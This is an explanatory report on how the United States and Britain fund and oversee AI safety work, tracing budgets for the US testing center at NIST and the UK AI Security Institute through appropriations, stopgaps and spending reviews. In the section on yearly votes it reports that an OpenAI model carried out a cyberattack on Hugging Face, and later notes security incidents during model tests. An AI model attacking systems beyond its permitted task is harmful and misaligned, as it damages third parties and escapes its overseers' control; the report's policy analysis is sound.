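# How governments fund and coordinate AI safety research, evaluation and oversight across agencies

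## What governments pay for, and how public money reaches an agency

Governments fund AI safety to keep artificial intelligence reliable and under human control. The money pays for research, for testing new models (called evaluation), and for overseeing the companies that develop them. Evaluation and oversight deal mostly with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have each set up a dedicated office since 2023, but none has put all the work into one agency or budget. It is split among measurement laboratories, research funders, intelligence services and regulators, many of them far older than the technology, and each negotiates its own funding.

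### What the money buys

Most government research money goes to outside organizations. A funder such as the US National Science Foundation (NSF) awards grants to universities, which spend them on salaries, students and computing time. Nobody knows beforehand which projects will succeed, and a doctoral student needs support for several years, so a research program needs lasting funding for many projects at once. For fiscal 2026, Congress appropriated $8.8 billion to NSF for all the sciences, enough for 10,000 new awards by the Senate Democrats' count, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*. The administration had requested a 57% cut, and Congress did not settle the appropriation until January 2026, three months into the fiscal year.

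Evaluation means testing a model for dangerous capabilities, unwanted behavior and the strength of its safeguards. Governments do much of this with their own staff, so the money goes on salaries, computing to run the models, and secure rooms and networks for tests involving weapons or cyberattacks. Recruiting staff is the main difficulty. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that people with these skills could easily earn more in private companies and that he wanted to recruit them for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Someone who leaves a well-paid job for a two-year post will want to know that the post will still exist in the second year. The rest of an evaluation budget has to be easy to reallocate, because developers release models on their own timetable and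 a new model may need tests that nobody had planned.

Oversight is an official body's power to demand information from developers, check their conduct and act on what it finds. Oversight funding pays for inspectors, investigators and lawyers, and for comparatively little computing. A case against a large developer can last for years, so the funding has to be steady and hard for the developer, or a politician who dislikes the case, to cut off partway through. A legislature can make the regulated companies pay, but the regulator's income then depends on the firms it is supposed to check.

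### Why several agencies share the work

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement laboratory of the US Commerce Department, has experience designing tests that other laboratories can repeat, but it has no general power to punish companies. The National Science Foundation (NSF) knows how to choose among thousands of research proposals. Security services have secret information about weapons and hostile states, and staff cleared to read it, but they can publish little of what they learn. Sector regulators have legal powers and know their own industries. The Federal Communications Commission, for example, used its authority over telephone calls to effectively ban robocalls with AI-generated voices. Mondaq's *Congress Enacts AI Provisions In Five-Bill Spending Package* (2026) mentions that ruling alongside the AI instructions that one round of spending bills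 gave to the Defense Department, the Treasury and the White House budget office.

Congress funds these bodies through twelve separate annual bills, each with its own ceiling. NIST and NSF share a bill with the Justice Department, NASA and the federal prisons. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81.06 billion for that bill. Defense and the Treasury get their money from other bills. An extra million dollars for AI testing at NIST therefore competes with spending on spacecraft and prison guards, but not with an AI project at the Pentagon, even if the two projects overlap.

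### One dollar in Washington

*The Executive Budget Process* (Fiorentino and Riccard, 2022) describes the usual calendar for a US budget, which starts about 18 months before the fiscal year begins. In September, 13 months ahead of the fiscal year, an agency sends its request to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. OMB's examiners question the request, change it and return their decision, a step called passback. The agency may appeal, in some cases as far as the President, who by law must send Congress a single budget for the whole government by the first Monday in February. For fiscal 2026, which ran from October 1, 2025 to September 30, 2026, the President requested $707.2 million for NIST's laboratory research, down from $857.2 million the year before, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026).

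Congress may ignore the request. Its own decision also involves two kinds of law, which *The Congressional Appropriations Process* distinguishes. An authorization creates or changes a program and may cap its funding, but provides no money. An appropriation lets an agency commit a stated sum. The difference matters when a politician announces a figure. For example, a House bill of 2026 would authorize $20 million a year for CAISSI, the US government's center for testing frontier AI (formerly the US AI Safety Institute and then CAISI), whose appropriation for that year was $10 million.

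Congress appropriated $843.9 million for NIST's laboratories, about 19% more than the President had requested, but it did so late. Much of the government had no appropriations for 42 days, until November 12, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025). A continuing resolution then covered NIST until the end of January. The House took up the appropriations bill on January 8, 2026, according to the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026).

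A continuing resolution is a stopgap law that keeps agencies running, mostly at the previous year's level, until regular appropriations pass. The President signed the current one on September 2, 2026, and it funds agencies through December 11, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). Congress set its funding at the fiscal 2026 "rate for operations." The act also bars programs that had no funding and authority in 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Section by Section*, so an agency cannot use the stopgap to start a new line of AI testing. By November 30, the House had passed three of the twelve regular bills for fiscal 2027 and the Senate none, IBTimes UK reported in *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*. Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Appropriations Committee, expected another stopgap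 until February or March, according to Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026).

After the President signs an appropriation, the agency must wait for OMB to release the money in portions, usually by quarter or by project, to keep agencies from running out before the year ends. OMB can also require the agency to take some further step before a portion becomes available. NIST's calendar for 2026 also includes an executive branch review of the agency's spending plan after the law is in place. When the agency then hires someone or signs a contract, the government owes money, which budget officials call an obligation. They call the later payment an outlay. The lag between the two varies with the activity. Salaries are paid within weeks, while payments for a building may take years. One program can therefore have different figures for the same year, depending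 on whether a source counts what the President requested, what Congress authorized or appropriated, or what the agency spent.

The budget rounds overlap. In late March 2026, NIST had its fiscal 2026 money, was waiting for the White House to finish the fiscal 2027 request, which was legally due in early February, and was about to start on fiscal 2028. An official who proposed a new kind of test that spring through the regular budget round could get money for it no earlier than October 2027.

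### One pound in London

In a spending review, the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, agrees spending limits with each department for several years at once, which is called a multi-year settlement. The government then asks Parliament to approve the spending one year at a time. Each department divides its limit among the bodies below it, such as the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

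The settlement does not itself authorise spending. The government must also submit yearly requests to Parliament, called the Estimates, which cover one financial year, from April to March. HM Treasury's *HMT Main Estimates* explains that the government asks for money and the House of Commons grants it. The Commons does not write a rival budget as Congress does. Hansard Society's *What role does Parliament play in the Spending Review* describes two stages for 2026–27. A Vote on Account before April 1 approves around 45% of departmental budgets, which keeps money flowing while Parliament considers the rest, and the Main Estimates cover the balance in late spring or early summer.

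The House of Commons agrees to the Estimates by passing a resolution that has only political force. A Supply and Appropriation Act makes the spending lawful, according to the Hansard Society's *How does Parliament approve Government spending plans?*. Departments can then draw cash from the Consolidated Fund, the government's general account at the Bank of England, and sign contracts within their limits. Toward the end of the year, the government can adjust the sums through Supplementary Estimates. If a department spends more than Parliament approved, it has to ask for approval afterwards, and the National Audit Office automatically issues a critical opinion on its accounts, the Hansard Society notes.

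A settlement is therefore a promise between the Treasury and a department, and Parliament has approved only the current year's money. The Estimates can also carry out changes the government makes in a Budget between reviews, according to the Scottish Fiscal Commission's *Supply Estimates*. The settlement gives the department a figure for planning later years, so it does not have to negotiate its whole budget again each spring.

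### How long money lasts, and what it may pay for

The US Constitution does not require yearly appropriations, though Congress has made them a habit since its first session. GAO (2005), the audit office of Congress, classes money by the time an agency has to commit it. The act that funds NIST for 2026 contains all the classes:

- One-year money lapses if the agency has not committed it by September 30. The $50 million for the Minority Business Development Agency has no later date attached, so it is of this kind.
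- Multi-year money stays open for a longer, stated period. The Census Bureau has until September 30, 2027 to commit $1.17 billion for its periodic censuses.
- No-year money stays open until the agency has spent it. NIST's research account, which includes its laboratories, works this way.

An agency with one-year money has five more years after that year ends to pay for commitments it made during the year, and then the Treasury cancels whatever is left. No-year money does not expire, but OMB must still release it each year, as Fiorentino and Riccard point out, and Congress has promised nothing beyond the sum in the act. NIST can carry unspent money into 2027, but unlike a British department with a multi-year settlement, it cannot count on getting more.

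An advance appropriation is closer to a settlement. The White House's *Terms and Concepts* defines it as money that a legislature votes now and that becomes available in a later year. For example, the fiscal 2027 act might give a laboratory $20 million that it could not use until October 2027. The laboratory could plan on the money, although a later Congress could still repeal the appropriation.

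Other rules limit what an agency may do with the money it has. Some money is ring-fenced, which means it may not be used for another purpose. The research account that contains NIST's laboratories also holds $405.3 million for outside projects that Congress listed by name, and the act forbids any transfer of that sum. The account's overall increase is therefore a misleading guide to laboratory funding. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill* puts that increase at $392 million over 2025, but the laboratories' own share fell by $13.3 million. Congress also sets looser limits. The statement that accompanies the act sets a minimum for NIST's AI research and measurement ("no less than" $55 million) but only a maximum for CAISI's share ("up to" $10 million), so NIST could have given CAISI less.

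If Congress has not reserved money for a specific purpose, an agency can usually shift it between programs within one account, though the agency often has to notify Congress first. It needs specific permission in law to move money between accounts. So if NSF had a million dollars left at the end of a year and the testers at NIST were short of money, NSF could not transfer the million to NIST unless a statute allowed it.

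A user fee is a charge on regulated companies that pays for the regulator's work. Applicants' fees fund the US Patent and Trademark Office in much the same way. The office's 2026 appropriation is $4.956 billion, and Congress expects fees to cover all of it. Congress must still pass the yearly appropriations act before the office can spend the fees it collects.

A crosscut is a table that adds up what several agencies spend on one subject. The President's budget usually includes some, and a table of AI spending by NIST, NSF and the Pentagon would be another example. A crosscut can reveal gaps or duplication, but it gives nobody control of the total. Under centrally planned funding, one body has that control and sets the goals, shares and timetable for several agencies or laboratories in advance. Such a plan may run for one year or for ten. Long-term funding need not be centrally planned, since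 a legislature can give a laboratory ten years of money and let it choose its own projects.

### Several years or one

Yearly bargaining has repeatedly interrupted agency funding in the United States. A 42-day gap in autumn 2025 was followed by a partial shutdown that ended in early February 2026, and then by a lapse at parts of the Department of Homeland Security from February 14 to April 30, the longest on record for a federal department according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026). An agency that cannot be sure of its money in December will hesitate to offer a specialist a three-year post or sign a long lease on computing. But the yearly vote also lets a legislature stop a failing program, or enlarge one because the models have changed. The European Union, by contrast, sets its budget ceilings for seven years. A body with guaranteed money can hire and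 build, but it can also spend the third year of its budget on a plan that the technology made outdated in the first.

Since well before frontier AI existed, governments have tried both long and short funding commitments, with and without central plans. Their experience is relevant to AI safety budgets, which all now raise the question of when a multi-year commitment works better than yearly bargaining and when it locks in a mistake.

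## The US testing center and the yearly appropriations round

CAISSI, the center at NIST that tests frontier models for the US government, received $10 million a year in fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop. It has had three names since its founding in 2023, and in 2026 it lost two directors and stopped publishing its assessments of new models. The President's budget for fiscal 2027 would more than double its funding, and the leaders of both parties on the House Science Committee also want it to grow. At the end of November, two months into that fiscal year, Congress had not approved the increase.

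### Three names since 2023

The Biden administration set up the center as the US AI Safety Institute, to lead federal work on AI safety and trust and to evaluate advanced models, according to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology. Developers took part voluntarily. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It is now also the title of NIST's general web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), which NIST last revised on September 30, 2026.

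The center continued much of its earlier work after it was renamed. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cited two people familiar with the center who said it was still testing frontier models and doing research, as it had under Biden. Its staff included Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment at OpenAI. The larger changes were in who ran the center and what the public could learn from it.

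In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, and Transformer links his removal partly to the administration's dislike of that company. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. In May the Commerce Department, without explanation, took down a section of its website about the center's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments. The center had not resumed publishing them when the Associated Press wrote about it on November 8.

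The center cannot legally require anyone to act on its findings. When the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, the center seems to have tested the technology days before Anthropic took it offline. According to Transformer, the tests had little effect on the decision, which presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders had fought over.

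The center may now have a second line of command. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The evidence is thin, since both spoke anonymously and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Some critics worry that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the President could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. An informal arrangement would also make oversight harder, because Congress cannot easily question officials about unwritten instructions.

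The administration could do all of this without changing the budget, so a ten-year appropriation would not have kept Burns in his post or the assessments public. Only a law on how the center appoints its director and publishes its results could have done that, and the center has no founding statute.

### Why the budget figures differ

Published figures for the center's 2026 budget range from $10 million to $15 million. The lowest, "up to" $10 million, comes from the statement accompanying the 2026 appropriations act, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ.

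NIST gives the center's 2026 funding level as $11.0 million in budget slides by Gates and Szakal, without explaining the extra million. It may come from NIST's AI program as a whole, for which Congress set a minimum of $55 million. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* records $56.0 million for that program, also a million more than the figure in the statement.

Transformer's figure of about $15 million includes borrowed money. The center has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to federal agencies' computer systems. Half the loan plus the $10 million appropriation makes $15 million. A loan helps a small office buy equipment before its budget grows, but it can't replace a larger budget because the office has to repay it.

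The 2027 request also appears in two versions. NIST's formal submission adds $16 million to the center's $11 million, for a total of $27 million, while the slides add $17.0 million, for a total of $28.0 million. The difference comes from how they treat inflation. The submission first raises the whole AI program's 2026 budget from $56.0 million to $56.9 million to cover higher costs, then adds $16.05 million for the center, which brings the program to $73.0 million. The slides count the program's entire $17.0 million increase as growth at the center.

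| Fiscal year | Kind of money | Amount for the center | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Appropriated | $10 million | FedScoop |
| 2025 | Appropriated | $10 million | FedScoop |
| 2026 | Appropriated | Up to $10 million | Federal Budget IQ |
| 2026 | NIST's own figure for the year | $11.0 million | Gates and Szakal |
| 2026 | Borrowed | About $5 million | Transformer |
| 2027 | Requested | $27 million | NIST |
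| 2027 | Requested, without the inflation step | $28.0 million | Gates and Szakal |
| 2027 | Appropriated | Stopgap through December 11, at the 2026 rate | IBTimes UK |

The table lists no authorization because Congress has not enacted one. The same differences in counting affect comparisons with Britain. The Associated Press says the center's $10 million is about one-eighth of the budget of AISI, its UK counterpart. In July, Transformer put AISI's funding at almost six times the center's.

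### What the President asked for

The request would pay for 34 new positions. Most are for technical specialists, such as AI research scientists, evaluation scientists and experts in offensive cyber operations, at salaries of $143,913 or $169,279. Pay and benefits would take only $5.1 million of the $16.05 million increase. Much of the rest would go to research contracts ($3.0 million), other outside services ($2.1 million), communications and utilities ($1.9 million) and equipment ($1.8 million). NIST could therefore spend a large part of the increase without outbidding other employers for staff.

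NIST also divides the increase by purpose. About $11 million would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign systems for capabilities, weaknesses and threats to national security. Another $5 million would pay for research and for publishing evaluations of frontier models. NIST told Congress that the increase would let it publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 instead of four, and twelve a year by 2029 instead of five. Shortly after requesting the money, the administration stopped publication of the evaluations. Unless it reverses that decision, Congress will have trouble judging what the money bought by the number of published reports, which is NIST's own measure.

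The center's budget increase is the only one in NIST's 2027 request, which would cut total laboratory funding from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. After adjustment for inflation, quantum research would lose 32% of its funding and biotechnology 35%. The largest cut, $52.9 million, would be to fundamental and applied metrology (the science of measurement), NIST's traditional specialty. Much of the center's credibility comes from that work, so these cuts could weaken the center even as its own budget rises.

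### The 2027 round in Congress

Outside groups had begun lobbying before the House wrote its bill. On April 21, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation sent House appropriators a letter with more than twenty cosigners, including universities, research groups and software companies. They asked Congress to raise funding for both NIST and the center but did not specify an amount (ARI, 2026).

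The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill on May 13 by 32 votes to 28 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill provided $725.4 million for NIST's laboratories, slightly less than the President requested. That was a cut of $119 million from 2026, according to *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*, by the committee's Democrats. With that total, NIST could give the center its full increase only by cutting other laboratory work slightly more than the President proposed.

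The same House bill nearly doubled the budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, to $450 million. That $215 million increase is more than twelve times the increase the President requested for the center. Appropriators were willing to spend more on controlling technology when they saw a national security case for it.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) acted much later, releasing the text of its bill on November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year the bill was supposed to fund. *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026) is a draft for a committee meeting that had not yet taken place, and the space for the date still reads June 2026. The committee's accompanying statement supports AI research at NIST in general terms, as one of several fields that matter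 to American competitiveness.

By then a stopgap was already in force. The House had passed it on September 1, well before the midterm elections, according to ABC News' *House passes funding bill, avoiding shutdown ahead of midterm elections* (2026). The elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, which changed what each side hoped to gain from waiting. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026), a law firm's newsletter on appropriations, described three positions in late November:

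- Tom Cole, the Republican chair of the House committee, wanted to finish as many full-year bills as possible.
- Rosa DeLauro, its senior Democrat, preferred to pass the uncontroversial bills and cover the rest with a short stopgap.
- Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, wanted a stopgap for everything, so that the new majority could negotiate the 2027 budget.

The center's funding increase had to wait until the two parties settled disputes unrelated to AI testing. They were hundreds of billions of dollars apart on the totals for defense and other spending, and some Democrats wanted to use the next stopgap spending bill to end funding for the war in Iran.

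Congress can make exceptions in a stopgap, which budget officials call anomalies, and one could let the center spend at a higher rate before the regular bill passes. In November the White House sent Congress a list of anomalies for a stopgap that could run through March 31. Its priorities included the Golden Dome missile defense system, NASA's Artemis moon program and a change to the rules on hemp products, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. Trapnell also mentions money for fighting wildfires.

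### What the delay costs

The stopgap covers 72 days, from October 1 through December 11. At $11 million a year, the center's share for that period is about $2.2 million. At the requested $28 million, it would be $5.5 million, a gap of just over $3.3 million. If Congress extends the stopgap to March 31, the period grows to 182 days and the gap to about $8.5 million, half of the requested increase.

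These figures are the most that the delay could have cost. They assume that Congress would otherwise have granted the whole request on October 1, although the House bill left little room for it. They also assume that NIST spends at an even pace and moves no money to the center from elsewhere in its research account, although it can move some within limits. The center may also have part of its loan left.

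For hiring, when the funding arrives matters more than the total. NIST assumed that the new positions would be empty for a quarter of the year on average, so it budgeted for 25 full-time staff instead of 34. A fifth of the fiscal year will have passed by December 11, and half by March 31. At that point NIST could not meet its hiring plan even if it filled every position the next day. During a stopgap, a manager can start advertising a job but cannot promise a candidate that Congress will fund it.

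NIST's accounts suggest that late funding is only part of the problem. In fiscal 2025 Congress passed none of its twelve regular appropriations bills, and a continuing resolution covered the entire year, according to *Final FY2026 NASA/NOAA Appropriations Bill Clears Senate, White House is Next* (2026). NIST's AI program had $51.0 million that year and committed only $38.2 million of it, about 75%. The program had 81 positions but paid for the equivalent of 67 full-time staff.

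The continuing resolution cannot fully explain this, because it covered NIST's whole research account, which committed $843.9 million, or 98% of its appropriation for the year. The change of administration, the uncertainty before the center's first renaming and competition from private employers are all plausible reasons the AI program in particular was held back, though NIST does not name one in its submission.

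The AI program kept its unspent money because NIST's research account holds no-year funds, which do not expire. NIST planned to commit $70.0 million to AI in 2026, $14 million more than that year's appropriation. An office that struggles to hire may therefore benefit as much from permission to keep unspent money as from a larger appropriation.

The 2026 appropriation was also late; the President signed it on January 23. An agency funded this late has to spend most of a year's increase in eight months, and then starts the next year under another stopgap.

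### How the executive can hold back money

OMB controls the release of appropriated money, so it can slow an agency's spending. The center is more exposed to such delays than most programs because its $10 million appears in the statement that accompanies the act, and that statement does not bind an agency as the act does.

The President can also ask Congress to cancel money it has already approved. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, he may withhold the money for 45 days of congressional session while Congress considers the request, and he must release it if Congress does not agree. He may also delay spending for reasons such as saving money or preparing for contingencies, but not simply because he dislikes a program. If he sends a cancellation request late in the fiscal year, one-year money can expire before the 45 days are over. This is known as a pocket rescission, and its legality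 is disputed. It would work poorly against the center, whose money does not expire, but an office can still lose job candidates during a delay of several months.

Congress tried to limit such moves in the 2026 act. Without congressional approval, agencies may not shift funds to create or eliminate programs, relocate offices or staff, or cut more than 5% of a program's employees or funding, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*. Senator Murray argued that the package would ensure "Congress, not President Trump and Russ Vought, decides how taxpayer dollars are spent". Vought directs OMB.

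The 5% limit gives a small office less protection than it seems to. If the "program" is all of NIST's AI work, funded at $56.0 million, NIST could take $2.8 million from the center, more than a quarter of the center's appropriation, and stay within the limit. Setting a minimum for the center in the text of the act would protect it better.

### What the yearly vote achieved

Yearly review protected NIST in 2026, when Congress rejected the President's proposed $150 million cut to the agency's research and standards work, according to a summary by the Senate Appropriations Committee. If the President's figures had been part of a multi-year settlement, as in Britain, legislators would have had fewer chances to overturn them. But the protection lasted only one year. For 2027 the President again proposed a deep cut to NIST's laboratories, and this time the House committee backed a slightly deeper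 one.

The yearly cycle also gives members of Congress regular chances to question officials. In August they began asking why the center no longer published its assessments, but it had not resumed publishing them by early November. Appropriators could go further and make publication a condition of the center's funding in the 2027 act.

The center's budget has not kept pace with its work, despite yearly review. The center received the same $10 million three years running, so inflation reduced what it could buy. Over the same period, developers released many more capable models, and Congress added to the center's duties. The 2026 agreement directed NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities and foreign models. In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. The next day, Representative Jay Obernolte,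 a California Republican, cited the attack as evidence that the center's work was urgent. By August, OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, according to the Associated Press.

The White House requested money for a larger center, its science adviser told Congress that the center could use it, and members of both parties agreed. Nobody in this account opposed the expansion, but the increase did not arrive on October 1. Under yearly appropriations, a small program can fail to grow simply because Congress has not finished its work.

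### H.R. 9363 and the $20 million ceiling

Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would give the center a basis in law. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on June 25, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 through 2032 and rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It also calls for a study of whether the center should leave NIST and have more powers and funding.

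A statute would make the center harder to abolish. The executive branch can rename or reorganize it without a vote, as it has done twice. A statute might also reassure people considering a job there. But appropriators would still decide each year whether the center got $20 million, $10 million or nothing.

The figure is also lower than the President's request. If Congress enacted the bill unchanged and then granted the request, it would appropriate $7 million or $8 million more than it had authorized. Congress can do that, but an opponent of the increase could point out that the center's own supporters had chosen the lower figure.

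Transformer attributes the $20 million figure to a House rule that bars a bill from giving an agency more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for the center. The Science Committee, whose members know the center best, therefore could not use the bill to set a much higher target. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chair, said at the meeting that he supported a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill's later progress. His remark is consistent with Transformer's explanation, though he did not mention the rule in the remarks Roll Call quotes.

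Accounts differ on what happened to a proposal for $100 million a year. Transformer, relying on two people familiar with the discussions, wrote that the rule had stopped the amendments before anyone formally introduced them. Roll Call and FedScoop reported that Obernolte offered an amendment for $100 million at the meeting and then withdrew it. Their version is more convincing because Roll Call quotes what he said when he withdrew it. He called $20 million "insufficient" but conceded that nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed. In both versions, the committee never voted on the $100 million.

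Obernolte also offered and withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the center could hire. The cap could matter as much as the money, since extra testing funds are of limited use without people who can design the tests. In July he told a hearing that the center probably needed closer to $100 million a year, the figure also used in his separate draft, the Great American AI Act.

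H.R. 9363 will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first. If it lapses, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it under Democratic majorities. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the Science Committee, has said she would have supported the $100 million amendment.

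## The UK AI Security Institute and its multi-year settlement

AISI has a planned budget of £60 million a year from April 2026 to March 2030. The Treasury agreed to this in the Spending Review of June 2025, and the Chancellor added £120 million in the Budget of October 28, 2026. AISI had already tested more than 30 advanced models and built a technical staff of over 100 before the first year of the settlement began, although that record makes it an obvious example for anyone who wants multi-year funding for AI safety.

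### Three sums and the years they cover

In 2023 the government gave an initial £100 million to a new taskforce on frontier AI, which became the AI Safety Institute (AISI) later that year. This was not a yearly budget. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), but it has its own line in the department's research figures only from April 2025. DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26* even gives that date for the institute's founding and shows no research spending for it in 2024–25, so these figures don't show how quickly the taskforce and the institute spent the first £100 million.

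DSIT (2025) allocated £66 million to AISI for 2025–26 and published the figure on April 4, three days after the financial year began. The budget had grown to £69.0 million by the Supplementary Estimate.

The 2025 Spending Review gave AISI £240 million over four years. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported it as part of £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. That October, DSIT (2025) published the annual budgets, which were £60 million for each year from 2026–27 to 2029–30. This was 9% less than the £66 million for 2025–26, and inflation would reduce its value further. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029–30 will buy what £56.5 million bought in 2026–27. DSIT said the money was to "maintain current operations", so it had not planned for AISI to grow.

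The newest funding for AISI is "an additional £120 million", which HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises without dates. The same document spreads £23 million for another body, the AI Economics Institute, over three years. If AISI's money is also spread evenly over three years, its budget will rise to £100 million a year.

| Financial year | AISI's budget | Kind of figure | Source |
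|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | £66 million | Allocated at the start of the year | DSIT |
| 2025–26 | £69.0 million | Revised budget late in the year | DSIT |
| 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £60 million a year, £240 million in total | Planned | DSIT |
| Not stated | £120 million in total | Announced in October 2026 | HM Treasury |

Accounts also differ on what kind of body AISI is. Civil Service World calls it a directorate of DSIT, while Osborne Clarke expected it to leave the department and become an arm's length body (*Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem*, 2025). DSIT's later accounts present AISI's tests as the department's own work, which fits a directorate better. A directorate answers directly to ministers, who can change its priorities without a new law.

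### What the Treasury fixes and what the department may move

In 2025, the Treasury set limits on DSIT's day-to-day spending up to 2028–29 and on its capital spending up to 2029–30, as DSIT (2026) explained in its memorandum on the yearly Estimates. Capital usually means buildings and equipment, but DSIT's capital limit also covers research and development. AISI is in the department's research plans, so it has a funding figure for 2029–30 even though the department has no day-to-day budget for that year.

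DSIT has considerable freedom over how it spends its money within its limits. In October 2025 it told research bodies to treat their yearly figures as "a guide". It may move some money to a later year when a project is late, give one program's unspent money to another, and reduce programs that perform poorly. The Office for Life Sciences, which supports medical research and industry, had a research allocation of £129 million for 2025–26 but ended up with £22.3 million. DSIT had transferred £43.1 million to the health department and the Scottish and Welsh governments, and most of the rest to the national research funder, UK Research and Innovation.

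Ring-fences limit this freedom, but AISI's budget did not have one in 2025–26. That year the Treasury's ring-fences at DSIT covered depreciation and "financial transactions", such as loans and investments in companies. DSIT needed the Treasury's express permission to use savings from those budgets elsewhere. DSIT was also discussing new ring-fences for the years of the settlement.

DSIT needs an agreement called a Budget Exchange to move money between years. In 2025–26 it used one to carry forward £180.0 million for European research programs and £34.3 million for rural mobile coverage. NIST's laboratories can keep unspent research money without such an agreement, so the American testers have more flexibility in this respect than the British ones, even though their budget is yearly.

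Parliament votes each year on DSIT's totals, not on AISI's share. AISI's £60 million is about 0.4% of DSIT's capital request for 2026–27, which was £15.2 billion. That request was 0.3% below the Spending Review figure, so the plan held at the first yearly vote. Members of Parliament can find AISI's share in a research table that DSIT supplies at the request of the Commons science committee, but DSIT warns that the table is not a firm spending commitment. The US Congress, by contrast, names a sum for CAISI. The British arrangement spares AISI a yearly fight in the legislature, but it also gives legislators little chance to defend AISI if ministers lose interest.

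### How the October Budget changed the plan

In May 2026 DSIT told Parliament that the Treasury had provided no additional money since the settlement. Five months later the Chancellor, John Healey, increased AISI's four-year funding total by half. In the meantime, security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models had alarmed governments, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. On October 22, governments and companies shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The technology industry's trade association, techUK, had also asked for a larger AISI before the Budget, according to its *Budget Bytes* (2026).

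The settlement did not rule out AISI's £120 million, because a Chancellor can raise a department's spending limits in any Budget. The Treasury had already raised DSIT's limits by £141.0 million during 2025–26 for an investment in the satellite company Eutelsat. If some of AISI's £120 million is for 2026–27, that part will normally go into the Supplementary Estimate early in 2027, and the rest will go into later Main Estimates.

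In practice, the settlement gave AISI a minimum to plan with, and the yearly Budget supplied the growth. The £60 million was a poor forecast of what the work would need, since ministers raised it less than seven months into the first of the four years. A later Chancellor could also lower the limits.

### Staff, tests and grants

DSIT's accounts for the year to March 2026 give the best official summary of AISI's work. DSIT (2026) reported that AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, signed access agreements with the major developers and published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI's evaluation software, Inspect, is free for others to use, and the department calls it an international reference point. The accounts also reported "over a 100 technical staff" at AISI. For comparison, NIST's whole AI program, which includes CAISI, funded the equivalent of 67 full-time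 staff in fiscal 2025.

These numbers measure activity. They do not show whether AISI investigated all thirty models at length or gave most of them only a short check, or how often developers fixed the faults it found. They also come from DSIT, which is describing its own institute. Still, outside researchers can check some of the work, because the software and the trends report are public.

Salaries probably take well under half the budget. At a high estimate of £200,000 a year per technical post, including pension and overheads, 100 posts would cost £20 million, less than a third of the £66 million allocated for 2025–26. The rest has to cover other staff, computing, secure facilities and research grants.

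The cost of AISI's computing is hard to estimate because Britain funds much of its public AI computing separately. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the 2025 Spending Review allocated about £1 billion to national computing capacity, mainly through the AI Research Resource, a set of machines for researchers and start-ups. AISI's £60 million does not include the value of any time it gets on such machines.

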